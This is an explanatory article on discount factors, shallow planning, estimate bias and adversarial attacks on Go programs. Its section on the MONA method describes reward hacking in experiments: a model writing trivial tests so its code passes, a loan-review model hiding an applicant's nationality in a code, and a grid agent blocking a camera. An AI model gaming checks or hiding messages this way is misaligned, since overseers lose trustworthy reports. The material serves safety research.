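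Designers can also keep the short search and add an estimate of the value beyond it. If the estimate is exact, the Bellman equation guarantees that even a one-step search chooses correctly. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent at step 3 that correctly values waiting at 0.72 will stop and take 0.75. Chess programs depend on such estimates, and Berliner's bishop example shows how an error in one can lead to a bad move. No estimate would help in the undiscounted stopping problem, because the next payment is always larger than the current one.

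The remaining approach leaves the weights alone and has the agent take its own inconsistency into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights. They look for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating at its own step. In the stopping problem, a two-step agent waits if it expects to stop at the next step. If it expects to wait at the next step, it can get a reward within its horizon only by stopping now, so it stops. In equilibrium, the agent's policy is therefore to stop at every odd step or at every even step. The agent at step 1 moves first, so it can choose the even pattern and get 2/3.

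Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy always exists under their assumptions, but there may be more than one, and different equilibria can yield different rewards. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) also finds several equilibria in a model of a government that weighs the welfare of successive generations. Lattimore and Hutter also show that some equilibrium policies do not maximise a discounted sum of rewards under any single set of weights, so an observer could not correctly describe such an agent as maximising one, however much of its behaviour they saw.

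Foresight can make an agent act earlier than it would like. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward it values at 8 or go on towards one it values at 9. It knows that if it goes on, its later weights will lead it to a different reward, which it now values at only 5, so it takes the 8. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) model people who give extra weight to the present. Those who foresee their later choices procrastinate less over unpleasant tasks than those who don't, but are even more prone to doing pleasant things too soon. An agent that foresees its later choices may also restrict its own options, like Lattimore and Hutter's recovering alcoholic, who pours the drink away in the morning.

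This remedy is better suited to an agent whose preferences really change than to one that is short of computing time. To predict its choice at the next step, a two-step planner has to work out what it will then expect to do at the step after that, and so on. It therefore has to search the whole future, which it was looking only two steps ahead to avoid. An agent that finishes each plan before making another needs far less computation and also earns 2/3 here, but it cannot react to anything its plan did not allow for.

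## Discount factors chosen for convenience

A discount factor cuts off future rewards gradually instead of sharply. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for almost nothing. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that an agent that discounts geometrically keeps to its plans. But it may still pursue something other than the stated objective, because designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to what they want the agent to achieve.

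### Reasons for discounting

Sometimes γ belongs in the stated objective. An investor who can earn 5 per cent a year has good reason to treat 105 next year as worth 100 today, which makes γ about 0.95 per year. A discount factor can also represent an agent's chance of surviving each step. If that chance is 0.99, a reward ten steps away has a probability of about 0.90 of arriving, and an agent that maximises its expected total reward will weight future rewards exactly as if it used γ = 0.99. Such an agent should discount less if it gets evidence that it will last longer, but that evidence is no reason to change a preference for early rewards.

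In other cases, designers discount because it makes the mathematics or the training easier. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues discuss tasks with no natural end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. The sum of rewards in such a task can grow without limit. A policy with a reward of 1 per step and another with a reward of 2 would both total infinity, but with γ = 0.9 their totals are 10 and 20.

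Discounting also helps value estimates converge. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 10, applying the Bellman equation once to both brings them within 10γ of each other. Shrinking an error of 10 to below 0.1 takes 44 such updates with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, the error need not shrink at all. A lower γ also reduces the noise in estimates. If every reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted total has a standard deviation of about 2.3 with γ = 0.9 and 7.1 with γ = 0.99.

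When a discount factor is chosen for convenience, how far ahead the agent looks in real time depends on how often it acts. With γ = 0.99, the weight on a reward halves about every 69 steps. That is about seven seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and nearly three days for one that acts every hour. An engineer who makes the robot act more often without adjusting γ also makes it more short-sighted.

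### A choice that depends on γ

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 at every step from now on (option A), or nothing for ten steps and then 2 at every step for ever (option B). The discounted values are

$$V_A=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_B=\frac{2\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

so B is better exactly when γ¹⁰ is greater than ½, which means when γ is above about 0.933.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
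|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 7.0 | A |
| 0.93 | 14.3 | 13.8 | A |
| 0.94 | 16.7 | 18.0 | B |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 180.9 | B |

Without discounting, B's total reward catches up with A's after 20 steps and stays ahead from then on. After a thousand steps, B has yielded 1,980 and A 1,000. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward always prefers B, which averages 2 per step against 1 for A.

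An agent with γ = 0.9 rejects option B at every step while B stays open. Neither more computation nor accurate information about B's reward would change its choice. The choice therefore reflects the agent's goal by the computation and information tests, even if its designers picked 0.9 only to make training stable.

### Blackwell optimality

In the example, every γ from 0.934 up to just below 1 leads to option B, so the choice of γ stops mattering above that threshold. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every environment with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold. A policy that is optimal for every γ above the threshold is called *Blackwell optimal*, and it also maximises the long-run average reward.

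This is because such an environment has only finitely many rules that assign one action to each state. For any two of these rules, the difference between their discounted values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is always zero, it can change sign only finitely many times as γ rises towards 1. Once γ is above the last sign change for every pair, the ranking of the rules stays the same.

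A designer who knew the threshold could therefore choose a γ just above it and keep most of the convenience of discounting without changing the optimal policy. But the threshold depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the agent usually has yet to learn. If option B required a wait of 100 steps instead of ten, the threshold would rise from 0.933 to 0.9931, and for 1,000 steps it would be 0.99931. Choosing a γ extremely close to 1 to be safe brings back the difficulties that discounting was meant to avoid. Naik and colleagues point out that most algorithms for learning discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1.

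With infinitely many states, there may be no threshold. In the stopping problem from the previous section, the best time to stop is step 3 when γ = 0.9 and step 31 when γ = 0.999, and it keeps getting later as γ rises.

### Maximising the average reward

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting has a deeper problem when there are too many states to list in a table. The agent must then use *function approximation*, computing its values or actions with a compact formula, such as a neural network, that cannot represent every possible policy.

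Researchers usually call a policy optimal under discounting if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Some policy always meets this condition when a table stores a separate action for each state, but often none does under function approximation. Suppose a robot's network can represent only two policies. One is worth 5 from the kitchen and 1 from the hall, and the other 3 from the kitchen and 4 from the hall. Neither is better in both places, so neither is optimal by this definition.

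One could settle the matter by weighting the states. Naik and colleagues consider using the agent's starting states, but object that a long-lived agent may never see those states again. They prefer to weight each state *s* by *d_π(s)*, the fraction of time that the agent spends there in the long run under policy π. But then the discount factor no longer matters:

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V^\pi_\gamma(s)=\frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

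Here *V^π_γ(s)* is the discounted value of policy π from state *s*, and *r̄(π)* is π's average reward per step. If we draw the starting state from π's long-run distribution over states, the expected reward is *r̄(π)* at every step, so the expected value of *V^π_γ(s)* is *r̄(π)*(1 + γ + γ² + …). Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

In practice, the choice of γ can change what an agent does. Algorithms such as Q-learning compare actions from the agent's current state, rather than comparing policies by where they lead in the long run. With γ = 0.9, repeatedly taking A has a value of 10, while B has a value of 20 once its ten-step wait is over. Before the wait, B has a value of only 7, so the agent picks A. Naik and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent chooses repeatedly between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of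 2 after five steps. They conclude that for such algorithms γ changes the problem the agent is solving.

Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward directly. An average-reward learner subtracts its current estimate of the average from each reward and adds up the differences without a discount. If the achievable average is 2, each step spent on A falls short by 1, and this shortfall recurs for ever. Waiting for B produces a total shortfall of 20, but only once. They note that learning algorithms for this objective have existed since 1993, including one much like Q-learning that provably converges.

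Their paper's title somewhat overstates the case. Weighting the starting states produces a well-defined optimisation problem, but they argue that it is usually the wrong one. It can be the right one if γ represents a real chance of death, because the agent may then not live long enough for its long-run average to matter.

Average reward, however, is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. An agent that takes A for a million steps before starting the wait for B still averages 2 in the long run, so it has no reason to start sooner. A Blackwell-optimal agent starts the wait at once, because postponing it by one step gains 1 and loses 2γ¹⁰, which is more than 1 whenever γ is above the threshold.

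### Short horizons when data are scarce

A low γ can make the agent better, rather than worse, at earning long-run reward when the agent has to learn how its environment works from a small amount of data.

Suppose an agent's stated objective has γ = 0.99. A familiar route gives a reward of 0.2 at every step, so it is worth 20. A new route gives nothing at first and then, with probability 0.1, gives a reward of 1 at every later step, so it is worth only 9.9. The agent doesn't know this probability and estimates it as the fraction of successes in its two past attempts at the new route. If at least one attempt succeeded, which happens 19 per cent of the time, the estimate is at least ½ and the agent wrongly switches to the new route. An agent that plans with γ = 0.3 switches only if its estimate is above two-thirds, so it makes the same mistake only if both attempts succeeded, which happens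 1 per cent of the time.

The short-sighted planner does better here only because the new route is bad. If the true probability of success were ½, the new route would be worth 49.5. The planner with γ = 0.99 would then correctly choose it 75 per cent of the time, and the planner with γ = 0.3 only 25 per cent. After a hundred attempts, the long-sighted planner would almost always choose correctly in both cases, and the short-sighted one would almost always reject the new route.

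Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this trade-off in general. They distinguish the discount factor in the stated objective, γ_eval, from the factor γ that the planner uses. The planner observes the result of each action in each state *n* times, builds a model from these observations, and follows the policy that is best in the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its value loss in the real environment is at most

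$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}\;+\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where *R*_max is the largest possible reward, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities.

The term on the left is the *bias*, the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor even if the model were perfect. It falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The term on the right is the *overfitting*, the loss from choosing a policy that fits the model's errors. It shrinks with more data and grows with γ, partly because |Π_γ| also grows with γ. When γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, unless there are ties. In an environment with ten states and two actions,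 at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal once γ is high enough.

The bound explains the trade-off, but its numbers are of little use. With ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, δ = 0.05 and 20 observations of each action in each state, the overfitting term at γ = 0.99 exceeds 8,000, even though no policy can lose more than 100. For environments of this size, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the bound is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples of each action, and at γ = 0.99 with more than 900,000.

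Intermediate discount factors did best in experiments with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. For each environment, they made many data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, even though they judged every policy with γ_eval = 0.99. The best factor rose with the amount of data in nearly all the environments.

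These environments suited short horizons because each action led at random to one of five states, so the agent rarely had to give up reward for long to reach a better state. In the choice between A and B, by contrast, every γ below 0.933 makes the agent choose the wrong option even with perfect data. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) find that, when the model is accurate, the possible loss from a short horizon depends on features of the rewards and state transitions.

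A designer can also use the data to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues split each data set into three parts, planned with two of them, and used the third to evaluate the resulting policy under γ_eval. Fixed factors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly with some amounts of data, but this method came close to the best of them every time. The designer still judges each policy by the stated objective and uses γ only to control how much the planner relies on its model.

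### What a lower discount factor does to learning

Agents that learn values directly from experience, without building a model, can also benefit from a lower γ. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show why for *temporal-difference learning*, which estimates the value of a fixed policy with updates much like those of Q-learning. *Regularisation* means discouraging a learner from fitting the accidents of its data, often by adding a penalty for extreme answers. Amit and colleagues prove that learning with a factor γ below γ_eval gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as learning with γ_eval and adding the penalty

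$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\hat V(s)^2$$

for each state the learner visits, provided one also scales the rewards and the learning rate to match. If γ_eval is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 times the squared estimate. So a lower discount factor pulls large value estimates towards zero, and does so most often in the states that the agent visits most.

In 2020, Amit and colleagues tested discount factors in 1,000 random 4 × 4 grid worlds. A lower factor improved the estimates when data were scarce, but helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. They also trained simulated robots for up to 200,000 steps and scored them on undiscounted total reward. The best factor was about 0.99 with 200,000 steps of data, and lower factors generally did better with less data. The robot results varied a lot from one task to another.

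Amit and colleagues compared lowering the discount factor γ with keeping it high and adding an ordinary penalty on large parameters. The two methods helped about equally in the grid worlds, and each did better on some of the robot tasks. A shortage of data is therefore a reason to regularise, but not necessarily to make the agent value the future less.

Arumugam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that plan with a learned model. They use the term *planner overfitting* for when the planner finds a policy that does well by exploiting the model's errors. Any restriction on the set of policies can help, because the loss is at most the value lost by excluding the best policy plus twice the largest error in the model's value estimates for the remaining policies. One of their restrictions is to plan as if the agent would act at random with probability ε at every step. In small random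 environments, this worked much like lowering the discount factor, and intermediate values of ε worked best.

They also limited the size of the policy. They trained a neural network on 40,000 recorded episodes to predict the physics of Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Then they optimised policies inside this learned model. Policies with more hidden units kept scoring higher in the model, but beyond about 250 units they scored lower in the real game.

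*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) shows that lowering the discount factor can also have the same effect on an agent's policy as a belief about the world. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.99 but believes it has about a 9 per cent chance of jumping to a random state at every step. Its optimal policy is the same as that of an agent with γ = 0.9 that expects no such jumps. The possible jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it affects the agent's choices only by reducing the weight on the future. An observer who knew only the policy could not tell whether the agent was impatient, expected to die or thought the world was unpredictable.

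### Discounting over long tasks

Designers can raise γ during training, so that the agent first learns from rewards that are easy to predict and later takes distant ones into account. Amit and colleagues trace this idea to work from 1997 and cite OpenAI Five, a 2018 system for the computer game Dota 2, as a large-scale example. Raising γ brings the surrogate objective closer to the stated one.

A task that ends doesn't need discounting to keep its total reward finite. But Naik and colleagues argue that tasks with extremely long episodes share the difficulties of tasks that never end, and a discount factor chosen for a short task can distort a long one. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a task. It can make a quick attempt that takes 100 steps and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, or a careful one that takes 200 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, the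 quick attempt is worth 0.22 and the careful one 0.12, so the agent chooses the quick one, even though the designer may have wanted only a high success rate. With γ = 0.999, they are worth 0.54 and 0.74, so the agent chooses the careful one.

### Short-sighted training as a safeguard

In all these cases, a short horizon is a compromise to make learning easier or more reliable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one to change what the agent learns to pursue. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Such an agent exploits errors in the reward function, rather than errors in its model of the world as an overfitting planner does.

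In a reward hack that takes several steps, an agent may first do something that looks harmless and earns little by itself, but makes a later evaluation easier to fool. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages that early step because an action's value includes later rewards. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes this encouragement by training each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

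By itself this would usually produce an agent with no foresight. MONA therefore adds an approval score to the immediate reward. An overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be for the future, and the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r^{\text{immediate}}(s,a)+r^{\text{approval}}(s,a)$$

The overseer may score an action using human judgement, another AI system or a lengthy research project, but must not base the score on what happened afterwards. In effect, the agent plans one step ahead, and the overseer estimates the later consequences.

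In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the model's code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, because they lead to a total reward of 2 rather than 1.6. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count towards the choice of tests, so thorough tests become the better choice if the overseer approves of them even slightly more.

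The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. In the other experiments, MONA prevented two behaviours that ordinary training produced. A model that reviewed loan applications learned to pass on the applicant's nationality in a hidden code, and an agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

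Farquhar and colleagues designed these settings to make multi-step hacking possible, and the tasks for language models had only two steps each. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but they don't show how often larger systems would need it. The researchers also found that multi-step hacking could return if the approval score depended on outcomes.

An agent trained with MONA provably has no incentive, when it chooses an action, to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current approval score, for example by making a bad action look promising to the overseer. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, and a model might still carry out a longer hack for some reason other than its reward.

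The main drawback of MONA is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players first thought was a blunder and later saw was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, missing such moves would only make the agent weaker, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward function may contain errors, some of the strategies that people can't understand will be harmful, and avoiding them with MONA means losing the good ones too.

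### A patient agent that looks impatient

An agent can also appear to discount the future even when its objective gives every reward equal weight. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes such an agent, which is perfectly patient but can foresee distant rewards only roughly.

The agent wants to know the value *u* of a reward *t* steps away. Before thinking about it, the agent expects rewards of this kind to average zero, with variance σ_u². It then imagines the future and gets a noisy estimate *s* = *u* + *noise*. The noise averages zero, and its variance grows in proportion to the delay, as σ_ε²*t*. A rational agent combines its prior expectation with this estimate and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so the agent's best guess is

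$$\frac{1/(\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t)}{1/(\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t)+1/\sigma_u^2}\;s\;=\;\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t}\;s\;=\;\frac{s}{1+\alpha t},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

Since the estimates are right on average, the agent's average guess is *u*/(1 + α*t*), which is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.1, the agent values a reward of 10 that is ten steps away at 5 on average. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a social scientist who fitted a discount function to such agents' choices would recover 1/(1 + α*t*), although the agents do not discount at all. The agents would appear to discount geometrically only if the noise grew exponentially with the delay.

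The agents also reverse their choices as hyperbolic discounters do. In the earlier choice between a reward of 0.65 in three years and a reward of 1 in four, with both variances equal to 1, about 47 per cent of agents choosing today would take the smaller reward. Three years later, when that reward is available immediately, about 62 per cent would take it. Gabaix and Laibson write that all agents would then take it, but their formula implies that only a majority would, because some agents still overestimate the later reward.

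An agent of this kind doesn't want to restrict its later choices, because it expects to know more by then, whereas a hyperbolic discounter that expects its preferences to reverse may want to. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that people seldom pay to restrict their own later choices partly because they expect to know more later, but people who fail to foresee their own impatience wouldn't pay either.

More computation also affects the two kinds of agent differently. If the patient agent imagines the future ten times and averages the results, the noise variance falls to a tenth, and so does α. It now values the reward of 10 at about 9.1 on average. An agent that really prefers early rewards would not change its choices. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people who had an extra hour to decide how to divide a task chose more patiently. They also cite a study in which monkeys seemed to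 discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but very little when a task with the same timing resembled foraging.

Noise also differs from discounting if the agent's prior expectation isn't zero. Discounting shrinks a distant reward or harm towards zero, whereas noise pulls the agent's estimate of it towards that prior expectation. Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent expects an average value of 1. An event that will be worth −1 looks neutral on average when ten steps away, and slightly good when further off. A discounting agent would give such an event little weight but would never seek it out.

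## Estimated values in place of the future

Like a chess program, a planner can stop after *d* steps and add a *value estimate* *V̂*, a cheap guess at what the rest of the future is worth. It then chooses the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\gamma^{k}r_k+\gamma^{d}\,\hat V(s_d)\Big]$$

where *s_d* is the state it reaches. In chess the only reward comes at the end of the game. Until the search gets that far, every *r_k* is zero, and the planner is simply trying to reach the position with the highest score *d* moves from now. That score is its surrogate objective.

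### What a chess score rewards

Counting pieces works fairly well as a chess score because the player with more pieces usually wins. But a program that maximises the count will also collect pieces when they don't help it win.

Suppose White can steer the game into either of two endings against a lone king, one with two knights, worth 6 points, and the other with a rook, worth 5. The program chooses the knights. Two knights can't force checkmate, so it has given up a certain win for an extra point. A deep enough search would find the checkmate with the rook, but that checkmate can take 16 moves, or 31 plies. A search too shallow to reach it still favours the knights, because the score stays at 6 as long as White keeps them.

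Programmers can add rules for this ending and for others where they find the estimate is wrong. Modern programs mostly learn their estimates instead. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, scores positions with a neural network, and its developers can now train such networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by another program, Lc0. These estimates are far better than counting pieces, but the planner still maximises an estimate.

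If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, a planner's choice is at most 2γ^*d*ε worse than the best one, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. In the worst case, the planner overrates the option it picks by γ^*d*ε and underrates the best option by the same amount. An error that is the same everywhere doesn't change the choice, but when errors vary, a maximiser tends to pick options it overrates.

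### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study what happens when someone takes value estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one. Let option *i* have true value μ_i and estimate *V_i*, and suppose that each estimate is right on average. If *i\** is the option with the highest estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}]=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i V_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i\mu_i\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

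The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for the best option, and that estimate is right on average. The second holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So on average the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate, and usually less.

The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is 0.85.

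The agent loses nothing there, because the three options are equally good, but it does lose value when it understands some options better than others. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the agent knows this exactly. Ten others are worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have the same kind of error as before. Each of the ten looks worse than the sure option with probability 0.841, so all ten do with probability 0.841¹⁰, or about 0.18. The agent picks one of the worthless options the other 82 per cent of the time, expecting 1.71 on average and getting 0.

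The table shows how often this happens with other numbers of uncertain options and other sizes of error.

| Uncertain options | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

The agent's random errors systematically bias it towards options that it understands poorly, and the bias grows with the number of such options. By the information test this is a mistake about means, because the agent would take a sure 1 as soon as someone told it what the other options were worth. Someone who watched it repeatedly turn down the sure 1 might instead conclude that it liked gambling.

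The effect is weaker when the true values are far apart, because a small error then can't reverse the ranking. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in the original paper, but this pattern remained.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate for the error it probably contains, as Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent does with distant rewards. If the true values are normally distributed with mean *m* and variance τ², and the errors with variance σ², the agent should replace an estimate *V* with

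$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

This is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls every estimate towards the average, and the noisiest estimates most.

If the agent knows that the ten uncertain options all have values very close to 0, τ² is tiny, so its adjusted estimates are all near 0 and it takes the sure 1. If the true values instead vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, some of the uncertain options are worth picking. The agent should then halve each estimate, so an uncertain option needs an unadjusted estimate above 2 to beat the sure 1.

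| Agent | Picks an uncertain option | Expects on average | Gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes estimates at face value | 94% | 2.2 | 1.13 |
| Halves its estimates | 56% | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Halving the estimates removes the disappointment. An adjusted estimate is the average true value of the options that would produce the same evidence, so it remains correct on average even for the option the agent selects.

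The agent also needs to know τ² and σ². It can estimate τ² from the options themselves. If its errors have a variance of 1 and its estimates of many similar options have a variance of 2, the true values must account for the remaining 1. Smith and Winkler make this kind of inference with a *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis, as does a separate paper published a year later. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by one of the later paper's authors, describes the overlap between the two papers.

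The error variance is harder to learn, because the agent would have to compare its estimates with true values. If it thought its errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 when it was really 1, it would multiply its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and pick an uncertain option 88 per cent of the time. Shrinkage also can't help much if the agent is badly wrong about a type of option and doesn't know it.

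### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning's update rule has the same bias. Each update treats the highest estimate for the next state, max *Q(s′,a′)*, as the value of the best action there. The resulting overestimate becomes part of the earlier state's estimated value, and later updates pass it to states further back.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias can be. If *n* actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, one update overestimates by an average of

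$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This is the largest the average bias can be with such errors. It is zero if the best action is so much better than the rest that the errors can't make another action look better. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in robot navigation, where many movements lead to similar places, and a smaller one in games, where few moves are good.

The formula also shows which states attract the agent. With ε = 1 and no discounting, a state with two worthless actions looks worth 0.33 on average, and one with ten looks worth 0.82. An agent that learned from these estimates would seem to value keeping its options open, even worthless ones.

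Overestimation can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal. Counting back from the goal, the correct values are 1, γ, γ² and so on, where γ is the discount factor. The agent finds its way by moving to states with higher values. A high γ makes neighbouring values nearly equal, and a low γ makes distant ones nearly zero. In either case, a small overestimate can make a step away from the goal look like an improvement. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that in the worst case no discount factor lets the agent follow a path of eight or more steps to the goal. For paths of 60 steps, the errors would have to be below 0.01.

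Their simulated robot behaved much as the theory predicts. Even with the best of six learning methods, it failed completely to learn its task when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one of the neural networks, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

### The double estimator

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, gives a striking example. A simulated gambler can place any of 170 roulette bets of one dollar, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. Walking away is the best choice. After 100,000 updates of every action with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learner that acted on these values would gamble for ever.

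A few lucky early wins are enough to start this overestimation. Every bet leads back to the same table, so one inflated estimate raises the estimated value of all the bets. The learning rate in this run was 1/*n* after *n* updates. At that rate, an overestimate shared by all the bets shrinks roughly as *n*^−0.05, so more than half of it remains after 100,000 updates. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, the bets' estimated values were still about $9.60.

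Some learning algorithms overrate seldom-tried actions by design, to encourage exploration. Van Hasselt points out that Q-learning's overestimates in roulette are different, because it kept overrating bets that it had tried 100,000 times.

His remedy is to learn two sets of estimates, A and B, from separate experience. The learner uses A to choose the action that looks best and B to estimate that action's value. If an action ranks highest because of a chance overestimate in A, B does not share that error. The resulting value is on average the true value of the chosen action, which can't be higher than that of the best action.

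The double estimator's average can be below the correct value. In the earlier example, with one sure option worth 1 and ten worthless ones, the correct value of the situation is 1. Taking the highest estimate gives 1.59 on average. The double estimator gives only 0.18, because A's highest estimate is for a worthless option 82 per cent of the time, and B's estimate of that option averages 0. The double estimator doesn't help the agent choose between the eleven options. It only stops the agent from overrating the situation when deciding whether to enter it.

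In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. Van Hasselt also tested both methods on a small grid where each step gave −12 or +10 at random, for an average of −1, and reaching the goal gave +5. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. Its underestimates probably did less harm than Q-learning's overestimates because they made wandering look worse than heading for the goal.

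The problem also occurs with neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, substantially overestimated values in some of them. The paper adapts van Hasselt's method to reduce the overestimation. The adapted method, Double DQN, doesn't train two fully separate sets of estimates, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial remedy.

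### Go programs that misjudge circular groups

The errors in these examples were random. A learned estimate can also be wrong in the same way about a whole class of situations. One of the clearest cases comes from a program that plays far better than any human.

KataGo is the strongest freely available program for the board game Go. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search uses these estimates to choose a move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97.3 per cent of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

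The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' own analysis of the games, KataGo's creator David Wu suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, and that these groups are normally very rare. Training therefore gave the network little practice at evaluating them.

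The opponent deliberately looks for the positions that KataGo overrates most, whereas the optimiser's curse favours overrated options by accident. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned this strategy from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

More search helped, but not enough, because most of the later positions it looks at contain the same ring and get the same wrong score. Looking at many positions therefore does less to cancel the network's errors than it would if those errors were independent. The search has to come close to the capture itself to find the danger, much as in the horizon effect.

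Wu responded by starting a small fraction of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. The new networks soon beat the original attacker almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.

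| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
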